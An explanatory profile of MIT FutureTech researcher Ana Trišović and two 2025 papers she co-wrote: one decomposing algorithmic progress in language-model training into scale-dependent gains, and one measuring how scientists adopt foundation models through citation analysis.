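# Ana Trišović's research at MIT FutureTech on computing power, algorithms and the economics of AI

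## Who is Ana Trišović, and what does MIT FutureTech study?

Ana Trišović is a computer scientist at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that measures how computing and artificial intelligence (AI) advance and how those advances affect science and the economy. She co-wrote two papers in this field in 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) concludes that most of the efficiency gains in training language models grow with the size of the training run. Trišović was one of several advisers to Hans Gundlach, who ran that project. She and Alex Fogelson jointly led *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson et al., 2025), which examined more than half a million scientific papers and found that researchers mostly work with AI models far smaller than those that developers now build.

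### Career

Trišović (Trisovic in many publications) comes from Serbia, where she earned degrees in computer science and mechanical engineering. In the March 2025 MIT News profile *For this computer scientist, MIT Open Learning was the start*, she traces her career to a free MIT course on data analytics with Python, which she took online in 2012 because her own school offered nothing like it. She went on to the University of Cambridge and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and finished a doctorate in computer science in 2018. According to *Ana Trisovic*, a biography from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, she contributed at CERN to LHCb, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, and to two projects on preserving research data. CERN Open Data publishes data from the experiments, and CERN Analysis Preservation stores the code and files behind a physics result so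 that others can repeat the analysis.

She then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Chicago, with the university library and an institute for energy policy. At Harvard she worked at the school of public health and at the Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which develops the Dataverse, a public archive where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. According to OpenForum Europe's 2024 speaker biography, *Ana Trisovic*, she edits for the *Journal of Open Source Software* and sits on the US national committee for CODATA, an international body concerned with research data.

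While at Harvard, she helped test on a large scale whether published research code still runs. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) took more than 9,000 files written in the statistical language R from the Dataverse and ran them on a clean system. On the first attempt, 74% crashed, and 56% still crashed after an automatic clean-up of common faults, such as references to folders that exist only on the original researcher's computer. Her later work on AI in science uses a similar method, applying one automatic check to a very large number of published items.

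### MIT FutureTech

MIT FutureTech is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), whose page *Ana Trisovic* lists her as a research scientist. The group's director is Neil Thompson, formerly a professor of innovation and strategy at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He has a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science, economics and statistics. According to a recruitment notice from MIT FutureTech, its computer scientists, engineers and economists study whether AI progress will speed up or slow down, whether it should, what holds back economic growth from AI, and what the risks are.

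MIT FutureTech says its mission is to "quantify the pace at which new technological capabilities are emerging" and to understand what follows when people adopt them. The algorithms paper is about that pace, and the science paper is about adoption. The group also advises governments and companies, partly through panels of the US National Academies.

MIT FutureTech has described a shift in computer hardware from general-purpose processors to specialized ones, which speeds up some applications and leaves others on slower chips. Its researchers also reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 papers on algorithms of many kinds, including those for sorting and searching. They found that, for problems of moderate size, 30–45% of algorithm families had improved at a pace comparable to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Work on the cost of AI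 covers the growing expense of training better models and, in a more recent paper on the group's publication list, the falling price of running them. The group's economists study which tasks a firm could profitably automate, a narrower set than the tasks a machine could do. Trišović's own research is part of the group's work on AI in science. Her colleagues also maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database that listed more than 700 risks from AI when it opened.

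### Compute, algorithms and data

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its error, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A small model has a few million parameters and a large one has hundreds of billions.

All of this is arithmetic, and researchers count it in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that a developer spends on training a model. (The similar-looking "FLOP/s" is a speed, the number of such steps a chip performs in a second.) For the usual kind of language model there is a handy rule of thumb:

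training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a hundredth of the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs that Gundlach and colleagues take as the training budget of a notable model in 2023.

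Comparing models also requires a measure of how good they are, and the algorithms paper uses pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the loss is its average error at this task. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the penalty is −ln *p*, the negative natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. When the average loss over a text falls from 3 to 2, the typical probability on the right token rises from about 5% to about 13.5%. Lower loss is better, though no model reaches zero, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly.

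Loss can fall for three reasons. First, the developer may use more compute to train a bigger model, train on more text, or both. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues adopt, a rate that multiplies compute by more than 280 in four years. Second, the developer may find a better algorithm, which here includes the model's internal design, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and the way compute is split between a larger model and more text. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Third, the data may improve, since a cleaner or better chosen collection of text can teach a model more for the same number of FLOPs. MIT FutureTech warns in one of its overviews of the drivers of AI progress that models' demand for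 data may be growing faster than the stock of suitable data.

These three sources are distinct, but their effects are hard to separate in the historical record because they changed together. A language model from 2023 used far more compute than one from 2013, along with newer methods and different text. To measure how much the methods contributed, researchers have to hold compute and text constant, either statistically or by training old and new designs side by side.

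The science paper also relies on the concept of a foundation model, which a developer trains once at high cost and many people then reuse or adapt for many tasks. Definitions vary, and Trišović and colleagues wrote their own with scientific tools in mind. Under their definition, the initial development must demand substantial data, compute and expertise, and the resulting model must be efficient to adapt across a wide range of later uses. This includes GPT-4, models that process biological sequences, and VGG and ResNet, which are image-recognition networks from the mid-2010s that are tiny by present standards. A reader who takes "foundation model" to mean "large language model" will misread most of the paper's figures.

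### Epoch AI and its list of models

Both papers rely on Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI trends and publishes estimates based on that data. Its best-known resource is a database of notable models, which records, where known, who made each model and when, how many parameters it has, and how much data and compute were used to train it.

To enter the database, a model should involve machine learning, report experimental results and contribute something to the field. Most entries also meet at least one test of significance, such as having more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a notable technical advance or use in an important setting. Epoch AI applies some subjective criteria to newer models, which have not had time to gather citations. Its staff find candidates in highly cited conference papers, literature reviews, older datasets and expert suggestions.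 The snapshot that Trišović and her colleagues obtained held 2,100 systems released between 1962 and 2024. Some were optimization methods or bare designs, which the team had to remove.

Such a list is good at catching the models that AI researchers consider milestones. It is probably worse at catching models that one scientific discipline uses heavily but the wider AI field ignores. The science paper says some models are likely to be missing.

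FutureTech and Epoch AI are also connected. Tamay Besiroglu, whom MIT FutureTech lists as an alumnus, co-wrote the 2022 paper that set out the criteria for the collection. Thompson, FutureTech's director, is a co-author of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. That paper is the source of the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, which the algorithms paper tries to break into its parts. The later paper therefore revises an estimate that Thompson helped to make. This counts somewhat in its favour, since he had no obvious interest in finding fault with the earlier figure, but it also means that the two studies are not fully independent.

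### Who did what

The algorithms paper has seven authors. According to its contribution statement, Gundlach, a research assistant at FutureTech, led nearly all of the work, including setting the direction, designing and running the experiments, developing the analysis and conclusions, and writing the paper. Fogelson, also a research assistant, conceived and wrote the sections on how the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison, and worked out the mathematics that lets the gain from a new method vary with compute. Anmol Sandhu collected the innovations to be studied. Trišović, Jayson Lynch, Jonathan Rosenfeld and Thompson contributed advising, figure design and editing, and Thompson supervised. The paper's findings are therefore better credited to Gundlach than to Trišović.

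Her part in the science paper was much larger. Trišović shares first authorship with Fogelson. She and Thompson conceived the study, raised money for it, and are its corresponding authors. She also collected the initial dataset, did the preliminary analysis, made figures, and wrote the first and later drafts. Fogelson built the software that processes the papers, curated the final dataset and carried out the formal analysis, so the paper's numbers depend at least as much on his work as on hers. Janakan Sivaloganathan worked on data collection and helped with the funding, and Thompson supervised the choice of methods.

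### Funding

The grant most closely tied to Trišović comes from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science. Sloan Foundation's *To explore utilization of traditional machine learning, deep learning, and foundation models* (2025) lists a $300,000 award to MIT with Trišović as the investigator. The grant pays for a systematic map of how the sciences use AI. The team plans to search the literature for citations of key AI papers, then use language models to judge how deeply each citing paper engages with the AI, from a passing reference, through use in the research method, to modification of the model. It also plans to compare disciplines by the size and openness of the models they choose. The project excludes administrative uses of AI. It is broader than the science paper because it also covers older and simpler kinds of machine learning.

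Sloan, Microsoft, and Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, a philanthropic partnership prominent in AI safety, funded both papers. For the algorithms paper, Sloan and Microsoft supported Trišović and Fogelson's share of the work. OpenAI provided research credits for the science paper. Both papers declare no competing interests. Still, Microsoft and OpenAI sell access to large closed models, and the science paper describes the limited use of larger models as unrealized potential, so a reader may reasonably want to know who funded it.

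### What Trišović has said in person

Trišović's public remarks are mostly about research practice and access to AI. She described her field to MIT News as "the science of science", the study of how research itself works, and said her current interests included the democratization of AI (how widely people can use and adapt it) and AI's effects on the scientific method. Her solo presentation for OpenForum Europe, *The AI Revolution in Science*, appears to be an early version of the science study, with data on over 1,000 foundation models and almost 100,000 papers citing them. Its subtitle includes the phrases "de-democratization" and "the vital role of open source", which suggest some of her concerns, although the abstract covers only data and method.

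She appears to have made no public statement on AI safety, catastrophic risk or how fast AI will advance. The algorithms paper discusses whether progress might slow down and what that would mean for governance, but it presents the joint views of a team on which she had an advisory role. MIT FutureTech's post *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) also presents collective views. In it, the group describes itself as "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the scientific revolution that the heads of AI companies predict, but agrees with them that AI is transforming science.

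## How much of AI's progress came from better algorithms?

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI. They gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, mainly from published papers, and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the cumulative gain at a factor of 22,000. Halving every eight months is a 2.83-fold gain per year, which would reach 22,000-fold in just under ten years. Over the full eleven years from 2012 to 2023, a 22,000-fold gain averages about 2.5-fold per year.

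Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that this gain grows exponentially with the publication date. In their main model, the gain is the same for small and large training runs.

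They did try versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the one they chose. The historical record therefore could not show whether the gains depended on scale, since later models were mostly larger too. It also could not show which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to answer both questions.

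### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measure algorithmic progress by compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If an old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss and a new method needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the new one 10¹⁷, the gain is 10. Earlier work usually treated this gain as a single number, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of C. An improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every compute budget, and scale-dependent otherwise.

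They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model, retrain it and measure how much computing power it needs. The test model had 3.6 million parameters and used the Transformer, the 2017 network design that most current language models are based on.

| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | shapes the signal inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | tells the model where each token stands | 1.44x |
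| Normalization after each layer's work to before it | keeps signals at a stable size | 1.87x |
| SGD to AdamW | sets the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67x |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | sets how large the adjustments are over time | under 1.05x |

These gains also overlap. When the team undid four of the changes together (all but the optimizer), efficiency fell by 1.33x, compared with the 3.55x expected from multiplying their separate effects. For the whole path from the older LSTM design to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, while a direct comparison gives 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the components of a modern model depend on each other, so putting one old part back does more damage than the part did in its original setting. Using individual training curves instead of fitted lines changes the measured figures to 2.7x for the four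 changes and 5.9x for the whole path, both still below the multiplied figures.

At this small scale, the tested innovations account for a gain of less than 10x. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from the literature that the untested ones contribute a further factor of less than 10. The combined gain is therefore less than 100x, at least 200 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000x.

### Gains that grow with the training run

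The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a leading design for language before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, LSTMs from 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers from 1.6 to 29 million, on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

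LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The 1.9 is their value for the irreducible loss, and subtracting it from the total loss gives the adjusted loss. The exponents set how fast the adjusted loss falls as compute grows. Ten times more compute cuts it by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer, so the Transformer's lead keeps widening.

At an adjusted loss of 3.4, solving each equation for C gives about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for the LSTM and 1.25 × 10¹⁵ for the Transformer, or about 7x as much compute for the LSTM. At a loss of 2.5, the LSTM needs 8.4 × 10¹⁷ and the Transformer 3.4 × 10¹⁶, a ratio of about 25x. Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9x and 29x, which differ from these ratios because the printed exponents are rounded. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the usual rule of six times parameters times tokens, so the second comparison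 relies on extending the fitted line beyond the LSTM data.

The gains from other changes depended little on scale. A Transformer trained with the older optimizer, SGD, improved with compute at nearly the same rate as one trained with AdamW. A "Retro" Transformer, with the four 2017-style components put back, had a scaling exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat both changes as scale-invariant.

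Their curves imply a Transformer advantage of about 77x at 2017 training budgets. Ho and colleagues had used historical data to attribute 60x to the switch to the Transformer. The two methods are very different, so their similar results offer some reassurance about the curves, at least up to 2017.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the total for 2023

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. This recipe is called Chinchilla, after their model. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

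For this comparison, Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula as true and calculated, without running an experiment, how much compute following Kaplan's advice would waste. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the Kaplan formulas give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formulas give about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla approach can match the loss of the Kaplan plan with 3.7 times less compute. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the saving at 2x to 4x for the largest models. The two recipes perform similarly at the scales Kaplan tested and diverge above them, so the gain depends on scale even though no exponent of the underlying law has changed. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe and then switched to Chinchilla's, but for many models nobody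 knows whether they did.

The 2023 total has three factors:

352 (LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The fits printed in the paper roughly reproduce the first two factors. By those fits, a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs would reach an adjusted loss of about 0.81, and an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it. That is about 1,400 times as much compute, close to the paper's figure of about 1,300 (352 × 3.7). The third factor is mostly a 2x allowance for mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from the literature. The rest comes from the small components, reduced to account for their overlap.

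Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated using logarithms. On that basis, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000x is still about 6.5 times as large as 3,360x. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, 3,360x works out to a gain of about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.5x a year for 22,000x.

An earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930x by 2023 and 21,400x by 2025, and commentators still quote those numbers. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026, still has the 6,930x figure.

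### Progress compared with what?

When the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. They imagine a developer who invents nothing new and trains the same kind of model every year, a modern Transformer with mixture of experts, on a budget that grows as budgets have in the past. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses every parameter for every token, they are 2x better in both the first year and the last, so the measured growth rate is zero.

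Steven Byrnes concludes from this, in his post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method, which counts the gains from running a one-time invention at a larger scale as new progress each year. Gundlach and Fogelson commented on a draft of the post. Byrnes roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to perhaps 10x.

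"Artifact" is a little strong, because a developer with a 2023 budget really does save more by using a Transformer than a developer with a 2017 budget did. But the result undermines the idea that the yearly rate is a rate of invention.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but raises the possibility that developers found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found ways to make better use of small runs. The experiments cannot rule this out because they compare only algorithms that people have invented.

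### How far the curves can be trusted

The Transformer runs only go up to around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, but the total applies to a budget of 10²² FLOPs, five orders of magnitude higher. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further, to about 10²⁵ FLOPs, where an LSTM would match the Transformer. No one has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

Small errors in the exponents grow when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed at its measured value. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When that loss was not fixed, the total ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x, but this second test overstates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses in the range the team measured. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case,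 so that finding is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360x.

Taken at face value, even the small difference between the modern and the Retro Transformer (0.093 against 0.089) would roughly double the 2023 total. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible.

The exponents also depend on how well the team tuned each design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe could narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did test one alternative, a two-layer LSTM, and it performed worse than their single-layer version. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, finds the case for scale dependence persuasive but describes the Gundlach paper as "heroically extrapolating". After speaking with Gundlach, Ho adds that the project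 was short of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues' 2x allowance for mixture of experts is another weak point. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), J. Tillman cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture of experts over dense models grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOPs and the other 20x at 10²⁰. Replacing the 2x allowance with 7x would raise the 2023 total to almost 12,000 and close most of the gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate. It would also undermine the example of zero growth against dense Transformers. If Tillman is right, the paper understates how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge in the current version that newer mixture-of-experts recipes may be scale-dependent, but place them outside the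 period they study.

### The part played by data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, so their experiments could not measure any benefit from better text. They estimated from the literature that data selection might contribute up to 3x and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) 1.68x, but left both out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain. Together, the two would account for about 5x of the missing 6.5x.

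Some researchers attribute far more of the progress to data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but added that new designs and optimizers had begun to contribute more than in the preceding few years. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to a 12.0x increase in compute, compared with 3.7x for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest.

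Their result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. The oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to Transformers, which was the largest gain in the other study. A 3.7x gain from six years of later model changes is consistent with modest improvements after 2017. The gains from different components also appear to overlap, as in the other study. The separate gains from recipe and text multiply to 44x, but the newest recipe and newest text together gained 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years.

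The 12x figure probably would not hold for large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because poor text uses up their limited capacity. Training on text that resembles exam material also raises scores on their benchmarks, which may help explain why the figure is so much higher than the 3x that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature.

### Rival estimates

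Estimates like the one from 2024 use data from models that developers chose to build, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how those choices can distort the result. A developer decides how much text to use after learning how good its methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, some of the gains from better methods look like gains from more text, so the estimate understates algorithmic progress. If developers with good methods use less text because they need less, the estimate overstates it. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%.

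Whitfill leans towards thinking that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress, based on one piece of evidence. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for text in the scaling law, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues obtained about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and the rate cannot be nine times too high. It is an exponential growth rate, so cutting it to a ninth would shrink the entire 22,000x gain to about 3x, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain than that between an LSTM and a Transformer at tiny scale. Their experiments avoid this bias because they set the compute and the algorithm themselves.

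More recent observational work uses benchmarks instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how capability increases with compute. For models at the frontier of capability, they found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x across the three families. The central figure rose to 9x when they considered only the models with the most efficient methods at each date. The calculation assumes that progress is the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test alternatives.

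In the FutureTech paper *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress was worth 7.5x between October 2022–September 2023 and July 2024–March 2025, or about 3.5x a year measured between the midpoints of those periods.

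| Estimate | Period | Yardstick | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | loss, published models | 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | loss, extrapolated experiments | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | easy benchmarks, small experiments | 1.57x |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023 to late 2024 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | recent models, up to GPT-5 | 38 benchmarks | 6x (1x–50x) |

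These numbers measure different things. The two estimates based on loss exclude most of what developers do after pretraining, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. The broader benchmark studies capture some of that work and cover the years when it became important. They also count any benefit from training text chosen to resemble the tests.

Ho's own guess in the Epoch AI review is about 10x a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The 10x figure is higher than every central figure in the table, and Ho acknowledges that it looks strange. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so 10x a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data and scale dependence both help explain this, but is not sure they fully explain it. Scale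 dependence also doesn't explain the most recent period, when capabilities kept rising without much growth in training compute. Ho considers better data the likelier cause of that rise.

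## Which AI models do scientists use, and how was this measured?

Trišović and colleagues measured how often scientists use AI models by examining how scientific papers cite the models. Authors who cite a model may have run it on their own data, retrained it for their own problem, or only mentioned it in passing, so the team sorted 1,432,152 in-text citations from 522,248 papers by how the authors used the model. It counts a paper as adopting a model only if the authors used the model as it was or customized it.

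### How the team built its database

The FutureTech AI in Science Database starts from Epoch AI's snapshot of 2,100 systems, of which 1,629 met the team's definition of a foundation model. The team included AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, but excluded the original Transformer because it was a design rather than a trained model that others could be shown to have reused.

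Epoch AI's records often lacked a model's size or its terms of access, so MIT undergraduates filled in what they could. They classified a model as open-weight if anyone can download and modify its trained parameters, as restricted if users can use it only through the developer's online interface, and as unreleased if outsiders cannot reuse it at all.

The team then found each model's paper in Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million publications, and collected the papers that cite it. This method misses models that developers announced only in a blog post. The team got most of the full text from Semantic Scholar, but also converted open-access PDFs because 62% of open-access papers seemed to lack reference data. This turned out to be a bug in Semantic Scholar's interface, and only 5% of the papers in the final sample came from the PDFs alone.

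Outsiders cannot yet rerun the analysis because the team will release the full dataset and code only after it has published the other studies that use them. Sivaloganathan, Trišović and Thompson published a related two-page conference paper, *Mapping the impact of foundation models on the UN sustainable development goals*, in 2025.

### Telling use from mention

The team gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, three sentences around each citation. They told it to pretend to be the paper's author and say whether the paper mentioned the cited model as background, used it without altering its parameters, or trained it further. In the team's tests, this worked better than older classifiers, a rule that treats every citation in an introduction as background, and prompts containing the whole paper.

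None of the three answers covers scientists who take a published design and train it from scratch. This is common with image-recognition networks such as ResNet, so some papers that the team counts as adopting a trained model may have used only its design.

A single sentence is enough to make a paper an adopter, which makes the count sensitive to small errors. The team labelled 100 sentences per category by hand and estimated that GPT-4.1-mini wrongly marks 2.8% of background sentences as use and 1.8% as customization, or 4.6% in total. If the errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences has this chance of at least one false adoption label:

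1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

Without a correction, papers that discuss a model at length but never run it would inflate the results. The team therefore estimated the share of false adopters among papers with a given number of citing sentences:

share of false adopters = (share of papers with exactly one adoption label × share of those labels that are wrong) ÷ (share of false adopters that have exactly one label)

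The classifier's output gives the share of papers with exactly one adoption label, and hand-checking gives the share of those labels that are wrong. At a 4.6% error rate, about 80% of false adopters (papers wrongly counted as adopting a model) with ten sentences would have exactly one adoption label. Suppose 10% of ten-sentence papers had exactly one such label and half of those labels were wrong. Then 5% of the papers would be false adopters with one label, and dividing by 0.8 gives about 6% false adopters in all.

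The hand checks covered only 20 sentences for each combination of label type and paper length, so a true error rate of 50% could easily appear as 30% or 70%. Where the team could not determine an error rate, it chose a value that would underestimate adoption. It did not correct for adopters that the classifier missed. To miss an adopting paper, the classifier would have to miss every sentence that shows adoption, and the average adopting paper has 2.9 of these among its ten citing sentences.

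The last step adjusts for papers behind paywalls. If 300 papers from one year cite a model and the team could read 100 of them, each of the 100 counts as three. This assumes that researchers use models in the same way whether or not their papers are behind paywalls. In eleven fields, including education, law, sociology and political science, each readable paper from 2024 counted as at least 15 papers, and the team left those fields out of its main comparisons.

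In 2024, 2.5% of publications cited foundation models only as background, 1.1% used one unchanged and 0.3% customized one. The adoption rate, which counts only publications that used or customized a model, was 1.5% (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). Counting every citation would give 3.9%, overstating adoption by 160%.

### What scientists adopt

Adoption rose from 0.06% of publications in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, growing about 50% a year. The rate varies widely by field.

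| Field | Adoption by 2024 | Most adopted model, 2019–2024 (share of adoptions) | Average size, in parameters | Average age of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 38% | BERT-Large (26%) | 635 million | 3.3 years |
| Computer science | 19% | ResNet-152 (12%) | 137 million | 4.7 years |
| Engineering | 4.3% | ResNet-152 (14%) | 57 million | 5.5 years |
| Biology | 1.7% | AlphaFold 2 (41%) | 101 million | 4.0 years |
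| Psychology | 1.1% | BERT-Large (17%) | 399 million | 4.5 years |
| Medicine | 1.0% | ResNet-152 (14%) | 73 million | 5.4 years |
| Chemistry | 0.9% | AlphaFold 2 (56%) | 117 million | 3.3 years |
| Economics | 0.9% | BERT-Large (15%) | 318 million | 4.6 years |
| Physics | 0.5% | ResNet-152 (16%) | 69 million | 6.0 years |

BERT is a Google language model from 2018, and AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. ResNet-152 leads in seven of the twelve fields compared, and vision models are the most used kind overall. Trišović and colleagues report that language models are gaining share. The growth rates they give for 2021–2024 don't obviously support this, since language models grew by 41% a year and vision models by 51%. Models for biology grew by 152% a year.

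Most chemists and biologists use AlphaFold without customizing it. Only 13% of adopting papers in chemistry and 24% in biology customize a model, compared with 34–47% in the other ten fields. These shares are hard to reconcile with the corrected 2024 totals, in which only about a fifth of adopting papers customize a model, so the field shares may not be fully corrected for false positives.

Since 2019, 78% of adopted models have been open-weight. Scientists can run these models on their own machines, retrain them and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat the work. The models are typically three to six years old when the paper appears. Part of that delay is the time it takes to do and publish a study.

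### The gap in size

In 2015, the mean model scientists adopted was 5.4 times the size of the mean model developers built. By 2024, the mean model built was 6.9 times the size of the mean model adopted. Scientists moved to larger models over those nine years, but developers' models grew about 37 times as much.

The averages in the field table appear to be geometric means, which a few giant models cannot dominate. A quarter of the models adopted in computer science have about 2 billion parameters or more, so an ordinary mean would be at least 500 million, but the table lists 137 million. If the 6.9x figure uses the same kind of average, it compares typical models, and the gap between the models scientists use and the very largest ones is far greater.

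Much of the gap comes from the age of the models. A 2024 paper that uses a five-year-old model is limited to the sizes that developers were building in 2019. Epoch AI's focus on notable models may also widen the gap, since many recent ones have been very large. Developers of leading closed models often keep parameter counts secret, so size comparisons must omit those models or rely on estimates.

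A difference in parameter count also does not necessarily mean an equal difference in ability. A smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one, as Chinchilla showed.

Papers published since 2023 use larger models, averaging 305 million parameters in computer science and 1 billion in linguistics. The average rose much less in biology, to 135 million. In economics, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has caught up with BERT-Large, and each accounts for 14% of adoptions.

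### Do small models hold science back?

Trišović and colleagues think using larger models may increase a paper's impact. In their data, a tenfold larger model is associated with 1.2 times as many citations and a 0.9-point higher journal impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). They call this evidence "suggestive", which is fair because model size explains little of the variation between papers, and well-funded teams may both use larger models and publish in better-known journals for other reasons.

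Even if size did cause the difference, closing a 6.9-fold gap would raise citations by only about 17% at the rate the team found.

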